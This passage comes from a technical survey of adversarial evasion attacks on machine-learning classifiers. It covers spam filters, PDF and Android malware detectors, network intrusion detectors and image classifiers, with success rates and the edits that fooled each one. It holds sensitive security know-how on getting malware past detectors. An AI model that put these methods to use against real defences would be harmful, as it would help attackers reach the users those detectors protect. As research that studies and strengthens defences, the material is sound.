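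They describe their attacker as having no knowledge of the target. But his editing tool, like the earlier one, inserts, deletes and replaces PDF objects, and both targets measure the structure those objects form. So although he no longer sees the scores, he still has a set of edits that suits the features.

### Query attacks on images

Query attacks on image classifiers use the same kinds of feedback. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) presents attacks for cases where the attacker has few queries, incomplete scores or only labels. These attacks fooled a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and Google's commercial Cloud Vision service. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) describes a label-only attack that starts from a picture the classifier already puts in the class the attacker wants,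 then takes random steps towards the picture the attacker wants to disguise. Lowd and Meek's method similarly starts with an email that gets through and makes it more like the spam.

Attacks on image and PDF classifiers differ in what the attacker can submit. A mixture of two pictures is still a picture, but Dang and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to find a series of files leading from one given PDF to another using only random edits. Image attacks also use numerical distance to judge whether a change is acceptable, so they don't need a sandbox to check the result. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes the usual aim as finding the smallest change that alters the label. The three label-only attacks tested in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) measure that change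 either by the largest difference in any one pixel or by the straight-line distance between the two images.

An image attacker without access to the model still knows how to set its inputs, unless the service preprocesses images in some hidden way, which queries can sometimes reveal. He uses queries to make up for not knowing the model g. The PDF attacker must also use them to make up for not knowing exactly how his edits change the features φ(z).

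### What "no knowledge" leaves in place

Recent malware studies state more explicitly what a "zero-knowledge" attacker still knows. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Ling, Wu and colleagues (2024) say that the attacker knows the detection task, the type of feature and the answers to queries. Their attack, MalGuise, edits a Windows program's control-flow graph, a map of the order in which blocks of its code can run. The attacker knows that the target uses static analysis based on such graphs. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) uses the same attack and also gives the attacker the feature type, along with the detector's score.

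Ling and colleagues also tried MalGuise on a detector that didn't fit this description. With each detector set to flag 1% of harmless programs by mistake, the attack succeeded at these rates:

| Detector | Input | With scores | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalGraph | graphs | 97.5% | 96.8% |
| Magic | graphs | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| MalConv | raw bytes | 34.4% | 31.4% |
| MalConv, after adjusting the edits | raw bytes | 97.8% | 95.2% |

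The adjustment used only the 25 kinds of filler instruction that appeared most often in successful attacks on MalConv. A poor match between edits and features therefore mattered far more than losing the scores, and feedback from the target helped correct it. The neural network that reads raw bytes was at first the hardest detector to evade, the opposite of what one would expect from the claim about raw data. Against five antivirus products, whose features Ling and colleagues didn't know, success rates ranged from 11% to 75%.

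Some studies give query attackers much more than the classifier's answers. *More Is Never Less* (2026), a study of Android malware detectors, gives knowledge of the features to every attacker except one that picks edits at random. The others, including the query-based EvadeDroid, choose from edits already known to add at least one feature the detector uses. This is a tougher test of a defence, but it can't show how well those attacks would do without the information.

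The classifier's answers can also help an attacker who knows all the features, because the attacker can try an edit and check the answer instead of running φ backwards. According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), attacks that edit real programs are almost always black-box because running φ backwards is difficult, though there are exceptions, such as the white-box attack by Pierazzi and colleagues.

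These results refute step 3 of the argument about raw data if "knowing φ" means having the list of features or the rules for computing them. The step still holds in a form close to Biggio and Roli's point that the attacker needs some idea of which edits will matter. He can start by guessing the type of feature, then use the classifier's answers to find which edits work, provided he gets enough of them.

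### Hidden scores and limits on queries

Hiding the scores does little to restore the need for feature knowledge, as EvadeHC and MalGuise show. Making the answers unreliable may not do much either. Lowd and Meek point out that if a filter gives wrong answers at random, a spammer can send more test emails and average the results, while ordinary users put up with the extra mistakes.

A limit on queries is more promising, because every useless edit uses up one of the attacker's queries. An attacker who already knows which features matter can use his few queries on edits likely to work. But the limit has to be low, because even without the stricter settings, EvadeHC would usually have stayed well within the 2,500 queries that Dang and colleagues allowed. Judging by their averages, a limit of 400 would have stopped most of its attacks on Hidost.

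The defender also has to be able to enforce a query limit. He can't count queries to a filter that runs on the attacker's own computer, as Chrome's phishing filter did. For an online service, Dang and colleagues suggest remembering submitted files and looking for a series of similar ones. Blocking accounts that submit too many malicious files would also give the attacker a reason to submit fewer of them. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises existing label-only image attacks for counting every query equally, when some answers may do the attacker more harm than others.

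An attacker who can't query the classifier at all still has some options. Lowd and Meek's spammer could get half of the blocked spam through with 112 to 149 well-chosen words. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a study of Gmail's defences, points out that both query attacks and transfer attacks remain possible when some details of a system are secret. *Tarallo* (2025), which presents an attack on detectors that monitor a program's API calls, includes a transfer experiment in which the attacker works out his changes on one model and tries them on another that he doesn't know. Both models read sequences of API calls, so he is still working with the right type of feature.

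A defender can also make old answers outdated by retraining the classifier. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, adding good words from the quick search reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63% for naive Bayes and by almost 100% for maximum entropy. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on spam altered in this way, both again blocked about as much spam as before the attack, but the spammer in this test kept using his old word list. Lowd and Meek could only "assume (and hope!)" that a filter's owner would retrain it faster than spammers could find new words.

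## Turning a desired feature vector back into a working object

An attacker who submits edited objects and watches the answers doesn't need to choose a target feature vector φ(z) in advance. An attacker who knows φ and has a model to work on can instead search directly for a vector x′ that the model accepts, following the model's gradient if it has one. He then has to build a real object z′ that satisfies φ(z′) = x′ and still does its job. This is the inverse feature-mapping problem, and he can face it even when he knows φ completely.

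### Why φ is hard to run backwards

The inverse problem has several separate causes, and the five-word spam filter is enough to show them.

Many objects share the same feature vector, as the cruise and holiday emails did. The vector doesn't show which still do what the attacker needs or, if they are programs, which still run.

Other vectors correspond to no object. Following the gradient may give a word count of −1 for "free" or 0.4 for "meeting", which no email can have. The attacker can repair such values by rounding them and setting limits.

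A vector that violates a dependence between features is harder to repair. Suppose the filter had a sixth feature, the total number of times its five words occur. In a vector with 1 for "meeting" and 0 for the total, each number would be valid on its own, but no email could have both.

The filter's φ has no useful gradient either, because changing one letter of an email changes a word count by a whole number or not at all. The spammer can work out from the model's gradient that the count for "meeting" should go up, but not what to write.

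### What the attackers of PDFrate wanted and what they got

All of these difficulties came up when Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate. They could compute its 135 documented features but could not directly change 67 of them. They could set 35 others to any value, mostly features describing metadata such as the author's name, the title and the dates. They could increase the remaining 33 but not reduce them, including the file size and the numbers of fonts, pages and images.

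The attackers only added content to the files, because removing or rewriting parts of a malicious PDF might have broken it. A PDF reader finds the parts it needs through the file's index of objects. To keep PDFrate fast and simple, its makers had it search the raw contents of the whole file for certain patterns instead of using the index. The attackers could therefore safely change PDFrate's features by adding material that a reader would never use.

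Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that two PDF readers treated the altered files as before. They also ran every malicious file through Wepawet, a malware analysis service, before and after the changes, and found that the attacks inside still worked. They admit that anyone who knows what to look for can trivially detect the additions.

They calculated the vectors they wanted in two ways. In a mimicry attack, they copied a harmless PDF's values for all the features they could change. They did this with 30 harmless files for each malicious one, tested the results on their own classifier and sent only the most successful version to PDFrate.

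The other method followed a gradient. PDFrate is a random forest, which has no gradient, so the method used a support vector machine trained as a surrogate and moved each vector in the direction that lowered the surrogate's score. A second term pulled the vector towards regions where harmless files are common. Without it, the search could have ended at a vector that the surrogate scored as harmless but that resembled no real file.

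Both methods calculated the desired feature values before the file was edited. Šrndić and Laskov then translated these values into edits one by one, ignoring how each edit would affect the other features. The table shows part of the result for one file after the gradient attack.

| Feature | Original | Wanted | Obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-case letters in the author field | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Capital letters in the author field | 0 | 1 | 1 |
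| Digits in the author field | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Other characters in the author field | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Length of the author field | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Fonts | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| Occurrences of the JavaScript keyword | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| File size | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |
| Relative position of the first form keyword | 0.07043 | 0.07043 | 0.00716 |

The desired feature vector gave the author field a length of 0 but also character counts of 2, 1, 3 and 5, which add up to 11. Each of these five values is possible by itself, but no file can have all five. The resulting file matched the four character counts, so the length had to be 11.

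The calculation also produced a negative file size, but the added content made the real file larger. The calculation called for removing all three JavaScript keywords, but the method could only add them. The last feature was not meant to change. It measures how far into the file a certain keyword first appears, as a fraction of the file's length. This fraction fell from 7% to 0.7% because the keyword stayed about 192 bytes from the start while the file became almost ten times as long.

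Unintended changes like this were common. In the mimicry attacks, Šrndić and Laskov found almost as many changes to features they couldn't set as to features they could.

### Missing the target and still evading the detector

The files worked well as attacks even though their feature vectors didn't match the desired ones. Šrndić and Laskov started with 100 malicious PDFs from PDFrate's own training data, which should have made the test harder for the attacker. The median score fell to between 28% and 42% for mimicry and between 29% and 34% for the gradient method, depending on what else the attacker knew. At least three quarters of the files scored below 50% in every version of the attack except mimicry by the attacker who knew only the features.

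An attacker therefore only needs a file whose feature vector falls on the side of the boundary he wants. If the vector he calculated is far past the boundary, a file that doesn't match it may still fall on that side.

The scores stayed above zero for another reason besides the inverse problem. The gradient attack moved every sample far into the harmless region of the surrogate, a support vector machine, but PDFrate was a different kind of model. Šrndić and Laskov blame the weaker result on this difference, which is in g rather than φ. They think the attack would very likely have evaded PDFrate every time if PDFrate had also been a support vector machine.

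They also compared PDFrate's scores with those of random forests they had trained on the features they knew. When they used PDFrate's training data, their forest gave the mimicry files a median score of 29%, and PDFrate gave them 28%. When they used substitute data, their forest gave 18% and PDFrate gave 37%. Not knowing some of the features therefore made little difference to their estimate of PDFrate's score, but training on substitute data made the attack look much more successful than it was.

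Smutz and Stavrou considered evasion when they designed PDFrate. They imagined an attacker who replaced a malicious file's six most important features with random values typical of harmless files. They simulated this by changing feature vectors, and detection got much worse. They then changed some of the malicious training examples in the same way, and the retrained classifier resisted the attack.

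Šrndić and Laskov reproduced both results with the ten most important features, but the same attack barely worked on real files. They could set only five of the ten features, and trying to modify more than one or two of them caused too many unintended changes. The defence had prepared the classifier for feature vectors that an attacker could hardly turn into files.

The defence gave no protection against the mimicry attack, which did produce working files. Detection accuracy fell below 10%. When Šrndić and Laskov retrained the classifier on examples of mimicry instead, it resisted mimicry. They conclude that the defence works if the defender predicts the attack correctly, which they consider unrealistic. They didn't know whether the online version of PDFrate used this defence.

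### What an altered object has to satisfy

Pierazzi and colleagues gave a general description of attacks that produce real objects. In their description, the attacker applies a sequence of edits T to an object z to get a new object T(z), and has to specify four kinds of constraint.

The available transformations are the edits he can make automatically. For PDFrate, these were additions only.

Preserved semantics means the object must still do what the attacker needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave the same way, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this by a set of tests that both the original and the altered version must pass. The strength of a claim that altered malware still works therefore depends on how thorough those tests are.

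Plausibility means the object must look genuine to a person who inspects it. This is often hard to check automatically, and some researchers have asked experts to judge altered objects instead.

The last constraint is robustness to preprocessing, which means the attacker's changes must survive anything done to the object before it reaches the model. If the spam filter changed "w1nner" back to "winner" before counting, the misspelling would achieve nothing. Formally, every cleaning step A that the attacker expects must leave the modified object T(z) unchanged, so A(T(z)) = T(z).

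Pierazzi and colleagues use these constraints to criticise earlier attacks. Grosse and colleagues evaded an Android malware detector by adding entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. The app kept working, but a defender could look for unused permissions and remove them. Rosenberg and colleagues attacked Windows malware detectors by inserting API calls that did nothing, which a defender could also filter out.

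Meeting the constraints often requires changes that the attacker didn't want. A program that calls a new function, for example, also needs valid inputs for it and whatever other code it depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting changes in the vector side-effect features and write them as η:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where x is the original vector and δ is the change the attacker wanted.

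The spammer's edits can also have side effects. After he has written "w1nner", his email has the vector (1, 0, 2, 0, 0) and scores 1.5. He wants to add one "meeting", so δ = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), which would lower the score to −0.5. The word would look odd alone, so he writes "Are you free for a meeting tomorrow?" This adds a second "free", so the side effect is η = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The score is 1.0, and the filter blocks the email. If he had written "I'll bring the invoice to our meeting", the side effect would have been one "invoice" and the score would have been −1.5.

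Side effects can thus help or hurt the attacker. If he chooses a vector that only just crosses the boundary, side effects may push the real object back or carry it further across. The same piece of code can have different side effects in two programs. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that the best real object can never do better than the best vector the attacker could reach in feature space, though it may equal it.

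The attacker's task is then to find

min f(φ(T(z))), taken over all T that meet the four constraints,

where f is a score that is negative when the attack succeeds. He can begin with random edits and learn from the results, as the genetic search against PDF classifiers did. Or he can begin with the gradient and look for edits that roughly follow it, as Šrndić and Laskov did.

### When a real attack must exist

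Pierazzi and colleagues prove one necessary and one sufficient condition for a real attack. Both use Ω, the limits that the four constraints place on changes to the vector. For instance, if the attacker can only add content, Ω may allow a count to rise but not fall.

The necessary condition for a real attack to succeed is that some change δ within Ω moves the feature vector x across the boundary. Each edit to the object changes x by some amount, and in a successful attack these amounts add up to a single change that takes x across the boundary. This sum lies within Ω because permitted edits produced it. An attacker can use the condition as a quick test, because if no change within Ω works, editing the object won't work either.

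The test is only as reliable as Ω. Grosse and colleagues limited their attack to 20 changed features. If no vector within that limit evades a detector, an attacker who can change 50 features might still evade it.

For the sufficient condition, the attacker must also know how to produce every change within Ω exactly. The proof assumes that he can edit the object to set any feature to any value without changing the others, so he can build the vector he wants one feature at a time. Pierazzi and colleagues give photographs as an example, since an attacker can change each pixel value independently.

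This condition is sufficient, and it explains why image attacks are straightforward, but most attackers need far less control. They need only one sequence of edits that works, however little control they have over the other features. Šrndić and Laskov couldn't directly change half of the features they knew and didn't reach the feature vectors they wanted, but most of their files still scored below 50%.

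Pierazzi and colleagues add a corollary for attackers with partial control. An attacker who can set some features exactly can search among those features alone and be sure that any vector he finds there has a matching object.

### Building evasive Android apps

To test their ideas, Pierazzi and colleagues attacked Drebin, the Android malware detector with yes-or-no features and a linear model. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Their attacker knew everything about both detectors, including the training data and the weights, so any remaining difficulty would come from building the app.

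They avoided the inverse problem by collecting real code in advance. For each of the 500 features that most strongly suggested a harmless app, they took five pieces of code containing that feature from harmless apps. They inserted each piece into an almost empty app and recorded all the features it added, to estimate its side effects. They threw away any piece that looked malicious overall. The attacker could then choose from code whose feature vectors he already knew, instead of inventing code to produce a wanted vector.

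For each malicious app, the attack program calculated how much each piece would lower the detector's score, ignoring features the app already had. It chose the most useful pieces until the predicted score was low enough, then inserted them all at once and checked the finished app against the detector. To keep the app plausible, no piece could add more than one new permission, and none could add a permission that Android lists as dangerous. The program made sure that the added code never ran, so the app's behaviour didn't change, and made it hard for automatic analysis to notice that the code was unused.

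The data consisted of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, Drebin detected 5,330 and Sec-SVM detected 4,108. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked only the detected apps. In one version of the attack, an app's score had to fall just below the boundary, and in the other it had to fall well into the range of ordinary harmless apps.

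| Detector | Score required | Apps built without tool errors | Of these, evaded detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | just past the boundary | 89.5% | 100% |
| Drebin | typical of harmless apps | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | just past the boundary | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | typical of harmless apps | 73.3% | 100% |

The headline success rate of 100% excludes every app that the software failed to build. The third column gives the rates with those apps counted as failures. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the build errors to bugs in FlowDroid, the analysis tool they used, and say the errors don't reflect a theoretical limit on the attack. That may be right, but the errors were more common for the hardened detector and for the more demanding attack, so an attacker with the same tool would have had more trouble in those cases.

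Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes. Pierazzi and colleagues tested whether the altered apps would install and start on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. Scano and colleagues later criticised limited checks of this kind, but the design of this attack gives another reason to expect the malware to keep working.

An earlier attack by Yang and colleagues also moved code between Android apps. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, it broke most of the apps it changed, on average after ten or more modifications. Evading Sec-SVM takes more than 50 changed features on average, so Yang's attack probably couldn't have done it.

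The results for Sec-SVM also cast doubt on the common practice of measuring security by the number of features an attacker must change. Evading the hardened detector did require changing more features, but the finished apps differed little from those made to evade ordinary Drebin in the general statistics that Pierazzi and colleagues compared. Counting changed features had therefore made the defence look stronger than it was. This was partly due to side effects, since one piece of harmless code can add many other harmless features along with the one the attacker wanted.

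### Why matching a profile exactly can be hard to compute

For some features, the inverse problem is hard in a precise mathematical sense. A detector of unusual network traffic can measure how often each n-gram, a sequence of n consecutive bytes, occurs and compare these frequencies with those in a profile of normal traffic. To match the profile, an attacker has to arrange his bytes so that every n-gram occurs with the right frequency.

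Matching the desired n-gram frequencies is difficult because n-grams overlap. In the word "MEETING", the three-letter sequences are MEE, EET, ETI, TIN and ING. Replacing the T changes three of the five. Every byte away from the ends of a message belongs to n different n-grams, so the attacker can't correct one frequency without disturbing others.

Šrndić and Laskov report that Fogla and Lee proved in 2006 that exact evasion of n-gram features is NP-complete. An attacker may know the whole n-gram profile and still face a long computation to match it. Lowd and Meek's NP-complete problem, by contrast, was about discovering how a model uses its features.

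How much this protects a detector is less clear. The theorem covers exact solutions in the worst case, and an attacker may face an easier case or need only an approximate match. Šrndić and Laskov write only that approximate solutions are "widely believed to be difficult in practice". Their own attack on PDFrate, which used other kinds of features, succeeded even though the vectors it produced were far from exact matches.

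### How much side effects matter

Side effects vary greatly between kinds of object. Pierazzi and colleagues compared eleven attacks, including their own, and found no side effects in the attacks on images, face recognition, audio and text, or in one that added bytes to the end of Windows programs. Three others had almost none, and the remaining three, two on Android apps and one on JavaScript code, clearly had them.

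The genetic search against PDF classifiers is among the attacks with almost no side effects, which is surprising given how many unintended changes Šrndić and Laskov saw in PDFs. This is probably because a change is a side effect only if it differs from what the attacker intended, and the genetic search never aimed at a particular vector but kept whatever lowered the score.

Even where side effects exist, they may not stop an attack. In *PAD*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) used an approximate inverse of φ to turn vectors into Android apps. They report from preliminary experiments that side effects didn't noticeably weaken attacks on a refined set of Drebin's features. The Android attack by Pierazzi and colleagues also had side effects, yet every app it managed to build evaded Drebin. One probable reason is that Drebin's features only record whether something is present. Adding one component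 rarely removes another, whereas PDFrate's lengths and positions can change whenever a file grows.

Li and colleagues also argue that a defender can ignore side effects when preparing a detector. If the detector withstands the strongest attack possible when every feature can be changed independently, within fixed limits on their values, it will also withstand an attacker who has to respect the dependencies between features, because they only reduce his options. It may make more mistakes on ordinary apps, though, because it has been prepared for changes that no attacker could make.

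This is the necessary condition of Pierazzi and colleagues from the defender's side, and it has the same weak point, which is that the fixed limits must include everything real edits can do. The defender also has to find the strongest vector, or one close to it, because withstanding a weaker one proves nothing about x̃*.

In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) tested two ways of retraining Drebin, MaMaDroid and a neural-network version of Drebin. They retrained one copy of each detector on altered vectors and another on altered apps, then tested both copies against real altered apps. Retraining on vectors helped less than retraining on apps, and in some cases it didn't help at all. The gap between the two reached 96%.

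These results are compatible with the argument of Li and colleagues, because a detector retrained on one attack has not withstood the strongest possible vector. But they show that calculated vectors can be a poor guide to what attackers will submit. One of Berger and colleagues' real attacks encrypts the fixed text in an app's code, and there is no reason to expect an attack that minimizes the change to the numbers in a vector to produce anything similar. Side effects may therefore do little to stop an attacker while still making the attacker's objects look very different from the vectors a researcher calculated.

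An attack can even rely on dependence between features. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, studied detectors that monitor industrial networks. These detectors group packets into time windows and compute features from each window. If a window ends after ten seconds, delaying a packet from 9.9 to 10.1 seconds moves it into the next window, which changes the feature vectors of both windows.

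Ennaji and colleagues used this to disguise malicious traffic by slightly shifting the timing of the attacker's own packets. The attacker needs a rough idea of how long the windows are, which is a small piece of knowledge about φ, but doesn't query the detector, calculate a wanted vector or change what the packets contain. Ennaji and colleagues note that common tools use only a few standard window lengths. The attack reduced detection when a traffic stream contained enough packets to move between windows, and had almost no effect otherwise. An attack that queried the detector succeeded more often but needed many queries for each window.

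In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) considers defenders who want to generate working variants of new malware to train a detector on. Rullo argues that a search that edits real malware to evade a detector can't guarantee a varied set of evasive variants, or even a single success.

No search can be guaranteed to succeed in every case. A search against the spam filter will never succeed if the only edits available replace words that the filter ignores, such as "cruise" with "holiday". The conditions proved by Pierazzi and colleagues also allow for failure, since the available edits may not produce any object that matches a vector that evades the detector. But a method can still succeed very often, as the genetic search did with all 500 of its PDF files.

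The objection is stronger in the situation Rullo considers, where a malware campaign has just begun. The defender has only a few samples to start from and may not have a well-trained detector to guide the search. Phantomware avoids the inverse problem by generating vectors inside an existing detector and never building files. A defender can train on these vectors directly, but an attacker would still have to turn them into working malware.

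## Why pixels can be attacked directly, and the threat model that followed

A vector that fools an image classifier is usually a finished picture that the attacker can save and send, whereas a vector that evades a malware detector must still be turned into a program. Finding the picture is hard because a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and small random changes to them rarely fool a good classifier. Most attacks therefore start by calculating a gradient with respect to the input.

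### The input gradient

To train a neural network, a program calculates how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It does this calculation by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time, from the output back towards the input. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use the same method to calculate how the output would change if each pixel value changed slightly. These rates of change, one for each pixel value, make up the input gradient.

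Biggio and colleagues wrote this out for a small network with a single layer of learned features between input and output. Let hₖ be the value of the k-th learned feature, vₖᵢ the weight from input i to that feature, and wₖ the weight from the feature to the output g. Then

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ · hₖ(1 − hₖ) · vₖᵢ.

The sum runs over all the learned features, so the attacker doesn't need to understand what any of them responds to. He does need full knowledge of g, which means having the weights v and w.

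Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used gradients to search for the smallest change r that would make a classifier f give a chosen wrong label l:

minimize ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ,

where m is the number of pixel values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an altered picture that was hard to tell from the original and that the network got wrong. On the ImageNet network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, or 1.7 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

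That search calculates the gradient many times. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that one calculation is often enough. Their fast gradient sign method changes the input x to

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

where J is the training error, θ the weights and y the correct label. The sign function keeps only the direction of each rate, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever increases the error.

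With ε = 0.25, this made one network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of a quarter of the full range is easy to see, but Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that each pixel in these images is essentially ink or no ink and that people can still read the digits. They also fooled a network trained on ImageNet photographs with ε = 0.007, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, but they demonstrate this on only one picture.

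### How tiny changes add up

The linear case shows why such small changes can have a large effect. If g(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w for every input. To raise the score, the attacker adds ε to each input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from each input with a negative one. Every term then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε · n · m,

where n is now the number of inputs and m the mean absolute weight. For the photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a change of one step (ε = 1/255), this gives

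150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9.

If the classifier turns its score into a probability the way Google's phishing filter did, a shift of 5.9 in the score can raise the probability from 5% to 95%, even though no pixel value has changed by more than one step.

Random changes of the same size do far less because they mostly cancel. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, the typical shift is ε · m · √n, or about 0.015, almost 400 times smaller than the shift from chosen changes. Szegedy and colleagues saw a similar contrast in a real network. It still got 51% of digits right after they added so much random noise that people could hardly read them, but it got none right when they used chosen changes about one sixteenth as large.

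A smaller image gives the attacker fewer pixels to change. An MNIST digit has only 784, so with the same weights, changing each by one step would shift the score by just 0.03. Attacks on digits therefore use a much larger ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, and the sign attack with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For logistic regression, the sign attack is the most damaging change possible within the limit.

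How easily a linear classifier can be fooled depends on how large Σ|wᵢ| is compared with the scores that ordinary pictures receive, so more pixels don't always make the attack easier. Suppose someone enlarges every picture by replacing each pixel with four copies. The classifier can give the same scores as before with weights a quarter of the size. Now n is four times larger and m is four times smaller, so the attacker's shift is unchanged.

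Researchers also disagree about whether the linear case explains why deep networks fail. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it does, because designers build these networks from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. For comparison, they attacked a radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives confident answers only near patterns it has learned. It still misread 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

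*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and behave exactly linearly within each one. If the linear explanation were right, a picture and its altered version should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the sign attack than in a random direction. This is strong evidence against the explanation as Goodfellow and colleagues stated it, but it doesn't make the attack any weaker, because the attacker only needs the error to keep rising along the path from the original picture to the altered one, even at a changing rate.

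### Why almost any pixel vector is a picture

A list of pixel values is a valid image if it has the right length and each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Most such lists look like television static, but any of them can be saved and displayed. One pixel's value doesn't restrict another's, whereas in PDFrate the length of the author field restricted other feature values. The only validity condition in the search by Szegedy and colleagues was that every value stay within its range.

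The altered picture also has to look the same to a person, which a small enough change more or less guarantees.

Rounding causes some trouble for pixel attacks, because a search may produce a value of 120.3, which becomes 120 when the picture is saved. Tondi (2018), in *Pixel-domain Adversarial Examples Against CNN-based Manipulation Detectors*, found that rounding tended to cancel the small changes made by existing attacks on detectors of edited images, so the attacks failed. Tondi's own method took rounding into account and succeeded with very small distortions. The sign attack with ε = 1/255 avoids the problem because it moves each value by exactly one step, except for values already at the end of their range, which it must leave unchanged.

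So the inverse problem nearly vanishes for pixels, though other data called raw, such as a program's bytes, can have stricter rules.

### Separating depth from raw input

The spam filters were simple models with hand-designed features, and the image networks were deep models with raw input. Comparing only these two can't show which difference matters. Researchers have also attacked simple models with raw input and deep models with hand-designed features.

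Biggio and colleagues used the same gradient method to attack simple models with hand-designed features and simple models that took raw pixels as input. One of the pixel models was a linear support vector machine that classified 784-pixel images of handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. The attacker knew the whole model and could change the grey levels by a total of 5,000, an average of about 6 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. The altered 3 barely resembled a 7, but the model reliably classified it as a 7. The demonstration used a single digit, so it doesn't give a success rate.

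The other was a linear support vector machine that detected malicious PDFs by counting about 100 keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them. With full knowledge of the model, he could almost always evade it by adding five to ten. He did only slightly worse with a surrogate trained on 100 files, but in both cases he knew which keywords to count. He could easily make a file with the counts he wanted here, since he could, for example, raise the count of the comment keyword by inserting comments.

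Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, attacked deep networks that took hand-designed features as input. Their networks had up to four hidden layers and used the same yes-or-no features as Drebin. The attack calculated the input gradient, found the missing feature whose addition would most help the app look harmless, changed it from 0 to 1 and repeated the process. Adding at most 20 manifest entries let between 35% and 84% of previously detected malware evade detection, depending on the network.

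| | Pixels | Hand-designed features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Biggio and colleagues: a 3 reliably classified as a 7 | Biggio and colleagues: malicious PDFs almost always missed after 5 to 10 added keywords |
| Deep network | Szegedy and colleagues: a misclassified near-copy found for every image tried | Grosse and colleagues: 35% to 84% of detected malware missed after at most 20 added features |

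The figures aren't directly comparable, because the attackers worked under different limits. But attacks succeeded in all four cells, so a gradient attack requires neither depth nor raw input. Depth mostly affects how the attacker calculates the gradient, while the kind of input affects what he can do with it. He can change every pixel value slightly, but he can only switch a few of Drebin's features from 0 to 1, and each switch is a large step that may change the gradient he was following.

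Grosse and colleagues note that an earlier attack on images of digits had reached a 97% success rate, and they attribute their own lower rates to the restrictions in malware detection. That explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different networks and data.

A gradient isn't always useful either. Biggio and colleagues also tried small neural networks on the PDF keyword counts and found them much harder to evade than the support vector machines. Far from the decision boundary, the networks' output was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. The attack worked better when it also moved the modified file closer to known harmless files, a technique Šrndić and Laskov also used.

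### Attacking pixels through hand-designed features

In all four cells, the attacker changed the numbers that the model received. If the object is a picture, the attacker can also change the pixels when the model receives features computed from them. Image forensics provides a test of this. Its detectors judge whether someone has edited a photograph, and some use SPAM features (unrelated to email spam), which are hand-designed statistics about the differences between neighbouring pixels. There is no simple way to turn these features back into a photograph.

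Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2017), in *A gradient-based pixel-domain attack against SVM detection of global image manipulations*, attacked support vector machines that used these features. They estimated how the detector's output responded to changes in pixel values. The simplest method would be to change one pixel at a time by one step, rerun the feature map and the model, and record the difference in output. That would take a million runs for a million-pixel photograph, so they developed a faster estimate. They also had to depart from ordinary gradient descent to keep the pixel values as whole numbers.

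The detectors looked for two kinds of contrast adjustment and for median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The attack succeeded in all cases. Chen and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 50 to 70 decibels, where higher means less distortion, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.8 to 0.08 grey levels per pixel. The attack also worked when the attacker's own support vector machine was trained on different photographs.

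*Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (2018) used the same method on 600 images and succeeded every time, with average ratios between 52 and 57 decibels. *Analysis of adversarial attacks against CNN-based image forgery detectors* (2018) describes another attack on SPAM features. This attack makes local changes to a picture until its features are close to those of an unedited one. It is effective but slow, because it recomputes the features at each step.

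These attackers needed a working program for φ that they could run on a picture, but they didn't need to invert φ, as *Improving the security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification* (2019) points out. So hand-designed features do not by themselves prevent an attack on the raw object. The nature of programs protects malware detectors more than hand-designed features do. An attacker can adjust a photograph slightly in thousands of ways that leave it looking the same, while changing one byte of a program may stop it from running.

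### Why attacks transfer between models with different learned features

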